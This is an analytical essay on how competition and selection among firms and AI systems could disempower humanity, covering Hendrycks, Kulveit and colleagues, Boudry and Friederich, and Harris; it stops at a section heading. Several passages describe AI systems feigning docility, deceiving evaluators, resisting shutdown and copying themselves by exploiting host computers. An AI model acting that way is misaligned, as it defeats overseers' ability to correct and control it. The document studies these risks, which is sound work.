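# Selection and competition arguments for AI catastrophe without a single misaligned agent

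## What these arguments claim

According to selection and competition arguments for AI catastrophe, humanity could lose control of its future, or die out, because of how firms, states and AI systems compete, even if no AI system turns against the people it works for. The better-known arguments in AI safety involve a system that acquires the wrong goals and seizes power. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed the competition arguments piecemeal since about 2004, and there is still no settled name for them. The terms "multipolar failure", "structural risk" and "gradual disempowerment" each cover part of the idea.

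The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an example in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. Each change raises profits, as the shareholders asked. If several such companies compete, no owner can easily stop automating, because one who keeps human managers has to pay them and sells fewer batteries. Later an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. Once this has happened everywhere, the economy still grows, adding mines, railways and factories, but it produces for itself and hardly any of the output is for people. Neither the shareholders, who wanted yachts and comfortable retirements, nor the customers, who wanted to drive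 their children to soccer practice, wanted this outcome.

Alexander acknowledged that every company should ultimately exist because some person wants something, since the first companies must sell to people, the next can sell to companies that sell to people, and so on. He suggested two ways this could fail by accident. The first is a closed loop, in which a firm that turns steel into mining robots trades with a firm that uses mining robots to get steel, and both expand without any other customer. As a small real example, he cited two bidding algorithms that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This is decent evidence that simple programs can drive each other to a result neither seller intended, but very weak evidence that a loop of companies could keep supplying itself with steel and electricity. The second is drift. If there are a hundred layers of companies between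 a mine and a consumer, and each layer preserves 99 per cent of what the layer below wanted (an invented figure), only about 37 per cent is left at the far end. Alexander didn't claim to know whether a whole economy could stop serving what people want in these ways, and he said he did not expect this future. He thought a superintelligent system would probably emerge from a laboratory first.

### The agentic and the structural chain

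The familiar argument, here called the agentic chain, begins when developers train a very capable AI system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. The cause is often goal misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers or users want. The system tries to get money and computing power and to avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. It may behave well until it is strong enough to win, and then it takes over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that current discussion of AI risk concentrates on this scenario and on deliberate misuse.

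A structural chain runs through competition, selection or incentives, and needs no particular system with bad goals. Selection is the process by which variants that spread faster come to make up more of a population. The variants can be AI models, but they can equally be firms, or ways of running an office. Their fitness is the rate at which others copy, keep or expand them. The writers in this tradition stress different steps, but most of what they say fits into six links:

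1. AI systems can replace people in most roles, including the roles in which people make decisions.
2. AI systems, firms and states differ from one another and compete, so that some spread and others shrink.
3. The ones that spread rely less on people.
4. Keeping people in control of AI systems costs performance.
5. Competitors do not hold back together, even if all of them would prefer that to the result.
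6. The loss of human influence becomes irreversible, and eventually deadly.

The first link concerns technology. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to decide which tasks are worth doing as well as carry them out, which would leave displaced workers with no more complex role to move into. This goes further than saying AI will be very useful, since a calculator is very useful but still leaves people to decide which sums are worth doing.

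The third and fourth links are easy to confuse. A firm could dismiss every clerk and rely very little on people, yet remain under the control of human directors who understand what the software is doing and can veto it. The firm loses this board only at the fourth link. The strength of that link depends on the oversight penalty, which is the share of competitive performance that an organisation gives up by keeping people in control of its AI systems. Directors who slow the firm down by a tenth of a per cent might keep their positions, but they are a serious handicap if they need a week to approve a deal that a rival's software closes in a second.

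All six links have to hold. As an illustration, someone who gives each link a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 53 per cent, and at 80 per cent each the total falls to about 26 per cent. This chain also fails under different conditions from the agentic chain. A reliable method for giving an AI system the goals its designers intend would remove the central premise of the agentic chain but would not break any of the six links. A rule that binds every competitor would break the fifth link but would do little about a system that was already scheming against its developers.

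Real cases could easily mix structural and agentic risks. For example, competition, a structural cause, might push a firm to release a poorly tested system that then seizes power, which is an agentic outcome. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that structural risks can be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, but that this category has vague boundaries.

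### Alignment as a matter of degree

People who work on the agentic chain often treat alignment as a yes-or-no question of whether a system would act against its developers if it had the chance. Kulveit and colleagues instead use the word for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, and the system can be an economy or a state as well as a piece of software. By this measure, today's economy is fairly well aligned. Anyone with a little money in a rich country can reliably buy coffee, thanks to farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly never think about the buyer. But the same economy sustains human trafficking, so its alignment is far from complete, and that alignment can rise or fall gradually.

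The structural chain depends on a gap between two of these measurements. One is single-user alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its own user or owner wants. In the battery company it stays high, at least as far as the owners' instructions go. The other is how well the economy as a whole satisfies people, including the owners, and it falls.

A critic might call this goal misspecification by the owners, who asked for profit when they wanted profit and a livable world. Alexander more or less concedes this when he says that companies pursue money, whereas people want them to make money without doing harm, which is more complicated and harder to measure. But the gap persists for different reasons in the two chains. In the agentic chain, the designers don't notice the gap or don't know how to close it. In the structural chain, an owner may see the gap and know which instruction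 would close it, but still not give that instruction because a firm that followed it would lose business to firms that did not.

### Why the owners go along

The standard model of such a bind is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Here two firms each decide whether to keep human oversight of their AI systems. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first, then firm B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

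| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops oversight** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps oversight, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. So A does better to drop oversight in either case, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both keeping oversight. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties consider worse than one they could have reached by agreement. Neither party is stupid or malicious, and the AI systems follow instructions in all four cells.

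This result depends heavily on the 4 that a firm earns by dropping oversight while its rival keeps it. Suppose the firm instead suffers accidents, loses customers to its careful rival and earns only 2. Then each firm does best to keep oversight if the other does, and both can stay at 3 as long as each trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game. Firms can escape the bad outcome much more easily in this game, since they need reassurance more than enforcement. Whether AI developers face the first set of payoffs or the second is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries. The table also shows a single round between two players who cannot sign a contract, which is about the least favourable setting for cooperation.

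Selection can produce the same result without anyone reasoning through a table. A chief executive might keep her human overseers on principle and accept the payoff of 0. Her firm would shrink while her rival's grew, and after some years most of the industry would operate without overseers, although she never changed her mind. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this mechanism when they predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who do not. If competition is strong enough, a survey of managers' intentions would therefore be a poor guide to where an industry is heading.

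### What counts as a catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a broader term. In the philosopher Toby Ord's widely used definition, it means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include extinction as well as a permanent condition in which people survive but can no longer shape what happens to them.

That condition is disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as being unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. They distinguish a milder and a harsher form within the economy. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps very well off, through shares or government payments, but gradually lose nearly all their say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich on paper, for instance because AI-run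 firms outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder form, permanent relative disempowerment, as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. A reader who cares about how well people live, but not about who runs things, might accept that outcome if people lived comfortably. Persuading that reader requires a further argument that the comfort will not last, which is why the sixth link has two parts. Irreversibility alone makes disempowerment a catastrophe only for those who value human control for its own sake or for what it could later achieve. An argument for extinction must also show that people without influence would end up without food, water or air.

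### Where the arguments come from

Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" argued that unguided evolution might continue to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating every kind of being we care about, and that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) extended this worry to nearly every kind of competition, from rats on an overcrowded island to arms races. In each case, competitors who give up something valuable for an advantage displace those who won't, until everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead. "Ascended Economy?" (2016) applied this argument to automated companies.

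Before 2019, policy analysts had mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) pointed to dangers that fit neither category, such as AI destabilising nuclear deterrence. They called their perspective structural because it concerns how a technology changes the incentives people face, for example by creating a new trade-off between a system's safety and its performance. In the same year, the AI researcher Paul Christiano published "What Failure Looks Like", part of which describes a society that keeps getting better at hitting measurable targets while losing control of whatever it cannot measure.

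In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. He names Alexander, Zwetsloot and Dafoe among his forerunners. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among AI systems is literally natural selection and will favour systems that spread at human expense. Kulveit and colleagues later shifted the focus from AI systems to the institutions around them, arguing that these institutions serve people largely because they still need people.

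These works vary widely in how far they exclude misaligned agents. Alexander says that automated companies with human-level intelligence would raise the ordinary AI alignment problem in full, since one might destroy South America to raise shareholder value. The companies in Critch's story turn out to have been pursuing objectives at odds with human survival. Hendrycks also expects deception and power-seeking, but thinks competition can produce them without anyone designing them in. Only Kulveit and colleagues try to argue all the way to catastrophe without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems.

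## When competition among AI systems is natural selection

Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens efforts to make AI systems safe and favours the designs that spread best. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Whether selection favours selfishness depends on how well the mechanisms that sustain cooperation among animals would work between people and AI systems. The first premise doesn't depend on the second, because selection can be strong whatever traits it favours.

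### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals differ from one another (variation), later individuals resemble earlier ones (retention, or heredity), and different variants spread at different rates (differential fitness).

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet all three conditions. They vary because armies, companies and private users adapt them to different purposes and give them different rules. In one of his illustrations, some less responsible companies replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Retention occurs when developers copy a model, modify it, or train a new model to imitate it. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, so some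 traits carry over. Fitness differs because people copy some systems and abandon others. An AI can spread because it is useful, because it merely seems useful, or because a company has built it so deeply into its daily operations that switching it off would be too much trouble.

Web browsers are his example of evolution in software. Users abandoned Internet Explorer even though Microsoft had prevented them from removing it, and the company released the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so a successful design spread into a rival's product.

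Browsers meet all three conditions, and according to Hendrycks, so do car designs, legal systems and musical genres. So if AI development is natural selection in this sense, we can infer almost nothing from that alone about where it is going. Hendrycks accepts in his lecture slides that the risk is a question of degree. He says the intensity of selection depends on how much competition and variation there is, and he expects a lot of both. He also measures evolutionary time in generations, which could be very short for software.

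However, even intense selection might matter less than the deliberate changes engineers make between versions. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter set of conditions for natural selection, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait must help cause some variants to spread more than others, and it must pass from one generation to the next "without developmental bias", which roughly means that copies do not tend to depart from their originals in a particular direction. AI developers introduce such a bias whenever they set out to improve a model. Godfrey-Smith's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection can still occur when one is broken, but something else is then shaping the population as well.

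### What is being selected

A claim that AI systems "spread" can refer to several kinds of thing, and different people decide what happens to each.

| Unit | How it carries over | What decides which ones spread |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in one network | Each training step starts from the current weights | The training objective |
| Model lineages | Developers reuse code, data and weights in the next version | Developers, with an eye on customers |
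| Deployments | An organisation copies a working set-up to another task or office | Managers and users |
| Firms | A firm keeps its routines as it grows | Profits, investors and bankruptcy |
| Practices | Firms imitate one another | Managers, under pressure from rivals |

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes this as selection among the many patterns in the random starting weights, because training strengthens the helpful ones and weakens the rest. But it also notes that gradient descent has no built-in way to generate new variation on top of what it has already built. Training is therefore at most a single round of selection, and it happens inside one model rather than between competing firms.

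Model lineages look more like species. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, gives the sequence from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as an example of descent. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic article behind that essay, Boudry and Friederich observe that companies also borrow freely from their competitors, especially when some publish their models. They argue that natural selection weakens as this borrowing tangles the lineages. Bacteria complicate this argument, because they pass genes to unrelated bacteria and evolve antibiotic resistance faster as a result. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* draws this comparison and describes how a language model might find and incorporate code that helps it replicate. Features still seem to spread when companies borrow them, which makes the borrowed feature a better unit of selection than the whole model.

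For the structural chain, the most important units are probably firms and practices. Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies the whole world with the same well-designed AI, and he attributes the good outcome to the lack of rival models. Such a monopoly would remove variation among models, but the laboratory's customers would still differ in how much they let the AI decide without them. If the firms that let it decide more grew faster, human involvement would decline across the economy even though every firm ran identical software.

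### The Price equation

The Price equation separates the effect of selection on a trait from everything else that changes it. Hendrycks cites it as evidence that Darwinism does not depend on biology, since it contains no reference to genes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form equivalent to this one:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

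Here $z$ is the amount of the trait an individual has, and $w$ is its fitness, the number of copies it leaves in the next round. A bar means an average over the population. $\Delta z$ is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its copies. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the AI deployments in an industry ask a person for approval before they act ($z = 1$) and leave 1.0 copies each on average. The other half act without asking ($z = 0$) and leave 1.2 copies each, because they are quicker. Average fitness ($w$) is then 1.1. The average of $w$ times $z$ is 0.50, and the product of their averages is 0.55, so the covariance is −0.05. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a change of about −0.045, so the share of deployments that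 ask for approval falls from 0.50 to about 0.455.

Counting deployments gives the same answer. Of 100 deployments, 50 ask for approval and 50 don't. The first group stays at 50 while the second grows to 60, so the share that asks for approval falls from 50% to about 45% (50 out of 110).

The second term, where deliberate redesign appears, has been zero so far because every copy resembled its original. If developers restore human approval in 5 of the 60 new deployments that lack it, 55 of the 110 deployments have it, and the share returns to one half. Averaged over all 110, that correction is about 0.045, which exactly cancels the fall. Developers need to change only one in twelve of the deployments that lack approval, but they have to do so every round because the deployments that skip approval are still quicker. With no correction, the share with human approval would fall to about 14 per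 cent after ten rounds.

The second term can also be negative. A manager who notices a competitor growing might remove the approval step from her own deployments, which would speed up the decline. Redesign then works in the same direction as selection, for the same reason.

How the total divides between the terms also depends on the unit. If an analyst counts firms, the manager's decision belongs in the second term, because one firm changed its practice. If the analyst counts practices, it belongs in the first, because one practice gained a copy and another lost one. The equation is an accounting identity that holds whatever the numbers are, so it can't settle whether selection or design dominates AI development. It does show that settling this requires measuring how much faster the less supervised systems spread and how much people correct them along the way.

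### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and most breeds are docile because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. To show that AI systems undergo it, he uses a broad meaning that includes breeding, but his prediction that they will become selfish relies on what happens under blind selection, when nobody with foresight chooses which individuals reproduce.

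People can intervene in both terms of the Price equation. They affect the second term by redesigning systems between versions, and the fitness values in the first by deciding which systems to release, buy or prohibit. If customers preferred the deployments that ask for approval strongly enough to swap the fitness values of 1.0 and 1.2, their share would rise to about 0.545 without any redesign. Similarly, a breeder who relies on random mutations can still produce a gentle dog by choosing which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich consider this control over reproduction more important than control over design.

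Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using what Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space, in which each evolving population has a position along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as a trait changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Populations with plentiful small mutations, faithful copying and smoothly changing fitness are close to the paradigm of natural selection. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply but do not mutate. Empires are also marginal because they expand at their neighbours' expense but have no clear offspring. To these dimensions, Boudry and Friederich add the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process. They place today's AI systems far from the paradigm on this dimension, because engineers make large jumps from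 one design to the next and can partly predict the results.

Hendrycks anticipated some of this. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive, so their choices are themselves a product of competition. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, and the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use. This disagreement is partly about terminology, but the substantive question is how freely developers can choose which traits to select. Someone who breeds gentle spaniels rarely goes bankrupt because a neighbour sells fierce ones, but an AI company with scruples might well lose its customers to a less scrupulous competitor.

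Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety, but regulators supervised both industries closely, so we can't tell from them what competition would have done by itself. Moreover, a passenger who chooses a careful airline benefits from the safety herself. A firm that keeps people in charge of its AI systems may be paying for something that mostly benefits people other than its customers, who would then have less reason to reward it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider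 range of uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well, but they deny that either difference would favour selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich's reply works better against the argument about selfish AI than against the structural chain, which does not depend on disobedient systems. In the worked example, a breeder who selected for convenience would produce more deployments that act without approval. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could fully control the reproduction of its AI systems and breed them for lethality.

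Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if humans lost control of their reproduction. An animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates, and an AI system would go feral by copying itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich expect that feral superintelligent systems competing for computing time and money over many generations could come to resist being switched off, and they consider this a grave danger to human societies. They add that even feral systems might not undergo blind selection, because an intelligent AI could plan its own successors.

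A clever system might also subvert its breeding by working out what its developers reward and pretending to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would have no reason to pretend unless it already had selfish aims, so the objection presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For the deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, they say, it would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

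### The missing model

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Economists and evolutionary biologists routinely model competition mathematically, and he could not see why Hendrycks had drawn such an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments alone. He wanted a model to include two facts. First, people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least for now, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. Second, people can offer AI systems contracts, much as an employer sets terms for an employee whose effort she can't fully observe, and can stop investing in systems that shirk.

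Cowen's complaint is about the support for the conclusion and does not show that it is false. Harris has since built something close to the model Cowen asked for, at least for his first fact. In it, each AI program designs possible successors, with probabilities that people do not control. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this allocation is the program's fitness. The designs form an endlessly branching tree, because a program that redesigns itself thoroughly will almost never return to an earlier version.

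When programs design their own successors, average fitness can fall. If copies are perfectly faithful, it cannot, by a theorem of the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher, and in the worked example above it rises from 1.10 to about 1.109. But a self-designing program might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and if the line has no branches, people have no better program to choose. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average rate at which a program's whole line of descendants multiplies. For instance, a program that doubles at once but whose descendants then halve in every round will lose to one whose numbers hold steady.

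Harris restores the upward trend by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, roughly one whose descendants stay just like it. Fitness then converges on the highest value the programs can reach. If people allocate computing power partly for real usefulness, and a program can gain more by deceiving its evaluators, evolution favours both usefulness and deception.

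This partly answers the charge of circularity, because deception spreads in the model without any program having a selfish aim. But Harris assumes that deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing power, the assumption would fail. He suggests basing reproduction on performance in well-defined tasks instead of on human judgement, which would make deception less effective. The model also takes the allocation of computing power as given and leaves out any response by the programs to what people do. It therefore can't represent Cowen's contracts or show whether competing firms would keep rewarding docility when it costs them money.

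### Systems that copy themselves

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", which they define as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The first correspond to domestication and the second to going feral. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, the three expect evolvable AI to pass on what it learns and to improve itself by design, without waiting for beneficial random mutations. They want humans to have absolute control over its reproduction.

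According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, the demand is so strict because the experts believe any imperfect control would favour systems able to escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This argument makes sense for a population that already reproduces and varies, but it is much weaker before then, since deleting an AI system that leaves no descendants does not select for anything.

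In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that competition among AI systems is still some way from natural selection. Developers already use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models, but he classes this as breeding because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that breeding can go wrong too, because as AI systems become more complex, people will increasingly have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying preserves traits, but natural selection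 also requires heritable differences that make some copies spread faster than others.

Much simpler systems come closer to meeting all three conditions. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a population of programs, each on a 32-byte tape, in which the ability to self-replicate emerges rather than being built in. The researchers compared this with a version in which the system copied the programs. When replication had to evolve, programs reached the same task from a wider range of ancestors at every mutation rate tested. People designed the environment and its tasks, but they did not choose which program to copy next.

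Language models have also met some of the conditions for natural selection. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), researchers had leading commercial models write the code, or "genome", for small language models that reproduce themselves. The small models showed inheritance and variation, but selection was harder to demonstrate, partly because the basic replicator already copied itself so well that it had little room to improve. The researchers therefore built a deliberately poor replicator, whose genome had places where a mutation could alter it slightly without killing it, and let it evolve in a population. Ordinary Python code has few such places because a random change usually breaks the program.

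Most of the systems that now vary and copy themselves without a person choosing each copy are small programs in laboratory experiments. Capable AI agents have copied themselves in tests, but those tests did not produce a population of agents that inherit differences and compete outside human control. Developers and customers still decide which commercial models have successors, so any selection among those models happens through their decisions.

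The boundary may be hard to spot in practice. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model, because a model that can't reproduce by itself might do so once it has tools, memory and access to other computers.

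## Whether selection favours selfish or cooperative AI

Hendrycks's second premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He uses "selfish" so broadly that this could be a strong claim or a weak one. One of his examples is an AI that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals. He also counts a chatbot that gains protection by crying "ouch!", a technology that keeps its users addicted, and a program that helps people build AI systems they understand less well. In his sense, an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers is selfish even if it is only being efficient, and so is a system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it does not know what a human is.

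### The broad and the narrow sense of "selfish"

Hendrycks defines selfishness by the spread of information, not by welfare or motives. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but the sting is selfish at the level of genetic information because it protects relatives in the hive that carry much of the same information. For the same reason, he often describes an AI as selfish if it helps other AIs but not people. An AI can be selfish in this sense without seeking power or preserving itself, because it might spread its information better by giving resources to its successors or sacrificing itself for similar systems.

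The example about jobs fits this definition poorly. A clerk who loses her job to software loses income, but her genes don't spread any less as a direct result. The software gains at the expense of her "information" only if that includes her way of doing the work. By that standard, the pocket calculator and nearly every other successful invention would count as selfish towards what they replaced.

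Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. This doesn't follow from the broad definition of selfishness, since payroll software can put clerks out of work while doing exactly what its owner wants. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about dogs. Cocker spaniels aren't dangerous just because their genes could be said to manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears. They argue that an AI would be selfish in the ordinary sense if it understood its own situation and wanted to continue existing whatever its designers wanted, which is far from true of a chess program that tries to win.

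The premise is therefore easy to accept in the broad sense but needs much more argument in the narrow one. The broad sense is enough for the structural chain, whose third link requires only that the systems and firms that spread rely less on people. Automation and dependence, both of which Hendrycks calls selfish, would meet that requirement. The narrow sense matters more to the agentic chain.

Whether AI systems cooperate may also depend on whether they are dealing with each other, their users, or other people. Two pricing programs that keep their prices high, for example, cooperate with each other and serve their owners at their customers' expense.

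### Five rules for cooperation

In evolutionary biology, a cooperator gives up an amount of fitness $c$ so that another individual gains an amount $b$. A defector gives up nothing. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors always do better than cooperators and eventually replace them, even though a population of cooperators would have higher average fitness. Biologists have described five mechanisms that can reverse this, each with a simple condition for when it does so under idealised assumptions.

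| Mechanism | Condition for cooperation | If help costs 1 and gives 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | $r > c/b$, where $r$ is relatedness | Relatedness above 0.2 |
| Direct reciprocity | $w > c/b$, where $w$ is the chance that the same two meet again | Chance above 0.2 |
| Indirect reciprocity | $q > c/b$, where $q$ is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | Chance above 0.2 |
| Network structure | $b/c > k$, where $k$ is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than 5 neighbours |
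| Group selection | $b/c > 1 + n/m$, where $n$ is the maximum group size and $m$ the number of groups | Maximum size below 4 times the number of groups |

**Kin selection.** A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry it too. Under Hamilton's rule, help can spread when the cost to the helper, divided by the benefit to the relative, is less than their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Hendrycks reverses the rule, writing that kin selection only happens when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. Help would then spread when it harmed the helper a lot and barely benefited the relative. The reversed rule also undermines his own argument that preserving us wouldn't help AIs spread their information, since we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. If our relatedness to AIs is zero, any sacrifice they made for us would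 have a cost-benefit ratio above it, so under the reversed rule we should expect them to make such sacrifices. His conclusion does follow from the correct rule, because the ratio can't be below zero.

Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another. Exact copies would have a relatedness close to 1, so they should help each other whenever the help benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. However, if many companies run the same model and managers copy the instructions that work best, selection acts on the instructions and not on the shared weights, so deployments with different instructions aren't close relatives for the purposes of kin selection. Whether AIs favour one another would therefore depend on what people or AIs were copying. AIs' lack of kinship with people rules out only one route to cooperation between them, since sheepdogs and shepherds cooperate without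 being close kin.

**Direct reciprocity.** Two individuals who meet repeatedly can each help as long as the other did so last time. If the chance of another meeting is $w$, they can expect $1/(1-w)$ meetings in all, and each gains $b-c$ every time. A cheat gets $b$ at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops helping. Cooperation therefore pays better if

$$\frac{b-c}{1-w} > b,$$

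which simplifies to $w > c/b$. Suppose help costs 1 and the partner's help in return is worth 5. With an even chance of meeting again, a cooperator expects two meetings and a total gain of 8, which beats the cheat's 5. If the chance is only one in ten, the cooperator expects about 1.1 meetings and a gain of 4.4, so cheating is better. The two are equal at 0.2.

Now suppose that a very capable AI loses 1 unit by helping a person and gains only 0.9 when the person helps in return. Reciprocity would benefit the AI only if the chance of meeting again exceeded 1.11, which is impossible. Even if the relationship lasted for ever, the AI would lose 0.1 in each exchange. This is essentially Hendrycks's objection. He thinks reciprocity might work with AIs about as capable as we are, but that far more capable ones would gain little from it, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

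But what people can offer AIs depends on what they control as well as how clever they are. At present, people decide which AI systems get computing power, electricity and money, and a system that gets none of these leaves no copies. When a customer renews a subscription, the product gains much more fitness than it loses by providing an hour of good service. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity makes sense as long as humans can benefit AIs, so his objection applies once AIs need neither our work nor our permission. The structural chain is supposed to explain how people lose their influence, and by then they would already have lost most of it. The failure of reciprocity could help explain why people would struggle to regain that influence, but it's a poor explanation of how they lose it.

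**Indirect reciprocity** means helping those who have a reputation for helping others. Hendrycks rejects this mechanism for the same reason, that people would have little to give in return. But reputation also works through third parties, so an AI that cheated a powerless person might lose business with a powerful firm that heard about it. This protects the powerless person only if the firm objects to the cheating, and it may not. A company that sells AI negotiators could attract clients because its product is known for being merciless to the other side.

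Hendrycks leaves network structure out of his list of mechanisms for cooperation. Cooperators can survive by forming clusters in which they mostly help each other, provided that each has few neighbours. The omission doesn't weaken his argument much, because he expects AIs to maintain thousands or even millions of relationships at once. With a thousand neighbours, the recipient of help would have to gain more than a thousand times what the helper loses. This threshold assumes simple cooperators who help every neighbour. AI agents that could identify cheats and refuse to deal with them would be using reciprocity instead.

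**Group selection.** A group of cooperators may outgrow a group of defectors, even though defectors do better within any mixed group. In the simplest model, with ten groups of at most 20 members, selection favours cooperation only if the recipient of help gains more than three times what the helper loses. If each group can have 100 members, the recipient must gain more than eleven times what the helper loses. Hendrycks objects that groups of AIs and people would lose to groups made up entirely of AIs, unless the people added something. He also objects that group selection makes groups more hostile to each other, as with chimpanzees, which are often kind to their own troop and merciless to others.

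According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg see a more hopeful possibility: people and AI might eventually evolve as one unit, as happened when two microbes combined to form the ancestor of complex cells. The idea is speculative, and it faces Hendrycks's first objection, since the partnership would need people to contribute something. Even if people were necessary to the partnership, they might have no say in it. The descendants of one of those microbes still power our cells, but they can no longer live on their own.

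Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent AIs would be more moral. He replies that this would make us safe only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. For instance, an AI convinced of utilitarianism might replace us with beings that produce more pleasure from the same resources. He makes a good case against relying on all three assumptions, though he doesn't show that any of them is false.

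All five rules describe blind selection, but developers and customers currently choose which AI systems to keep and copy. Boudry stresses in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the outcome depends on who controls the selection. Customer choice is a strong reason to expect AI systems to help their users, even without kinship or reciprocity. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to help anyone else. For example, a landlord choosing software to set rents has an incentive to pick a program that benefits landlords.

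### Language models in repeated games

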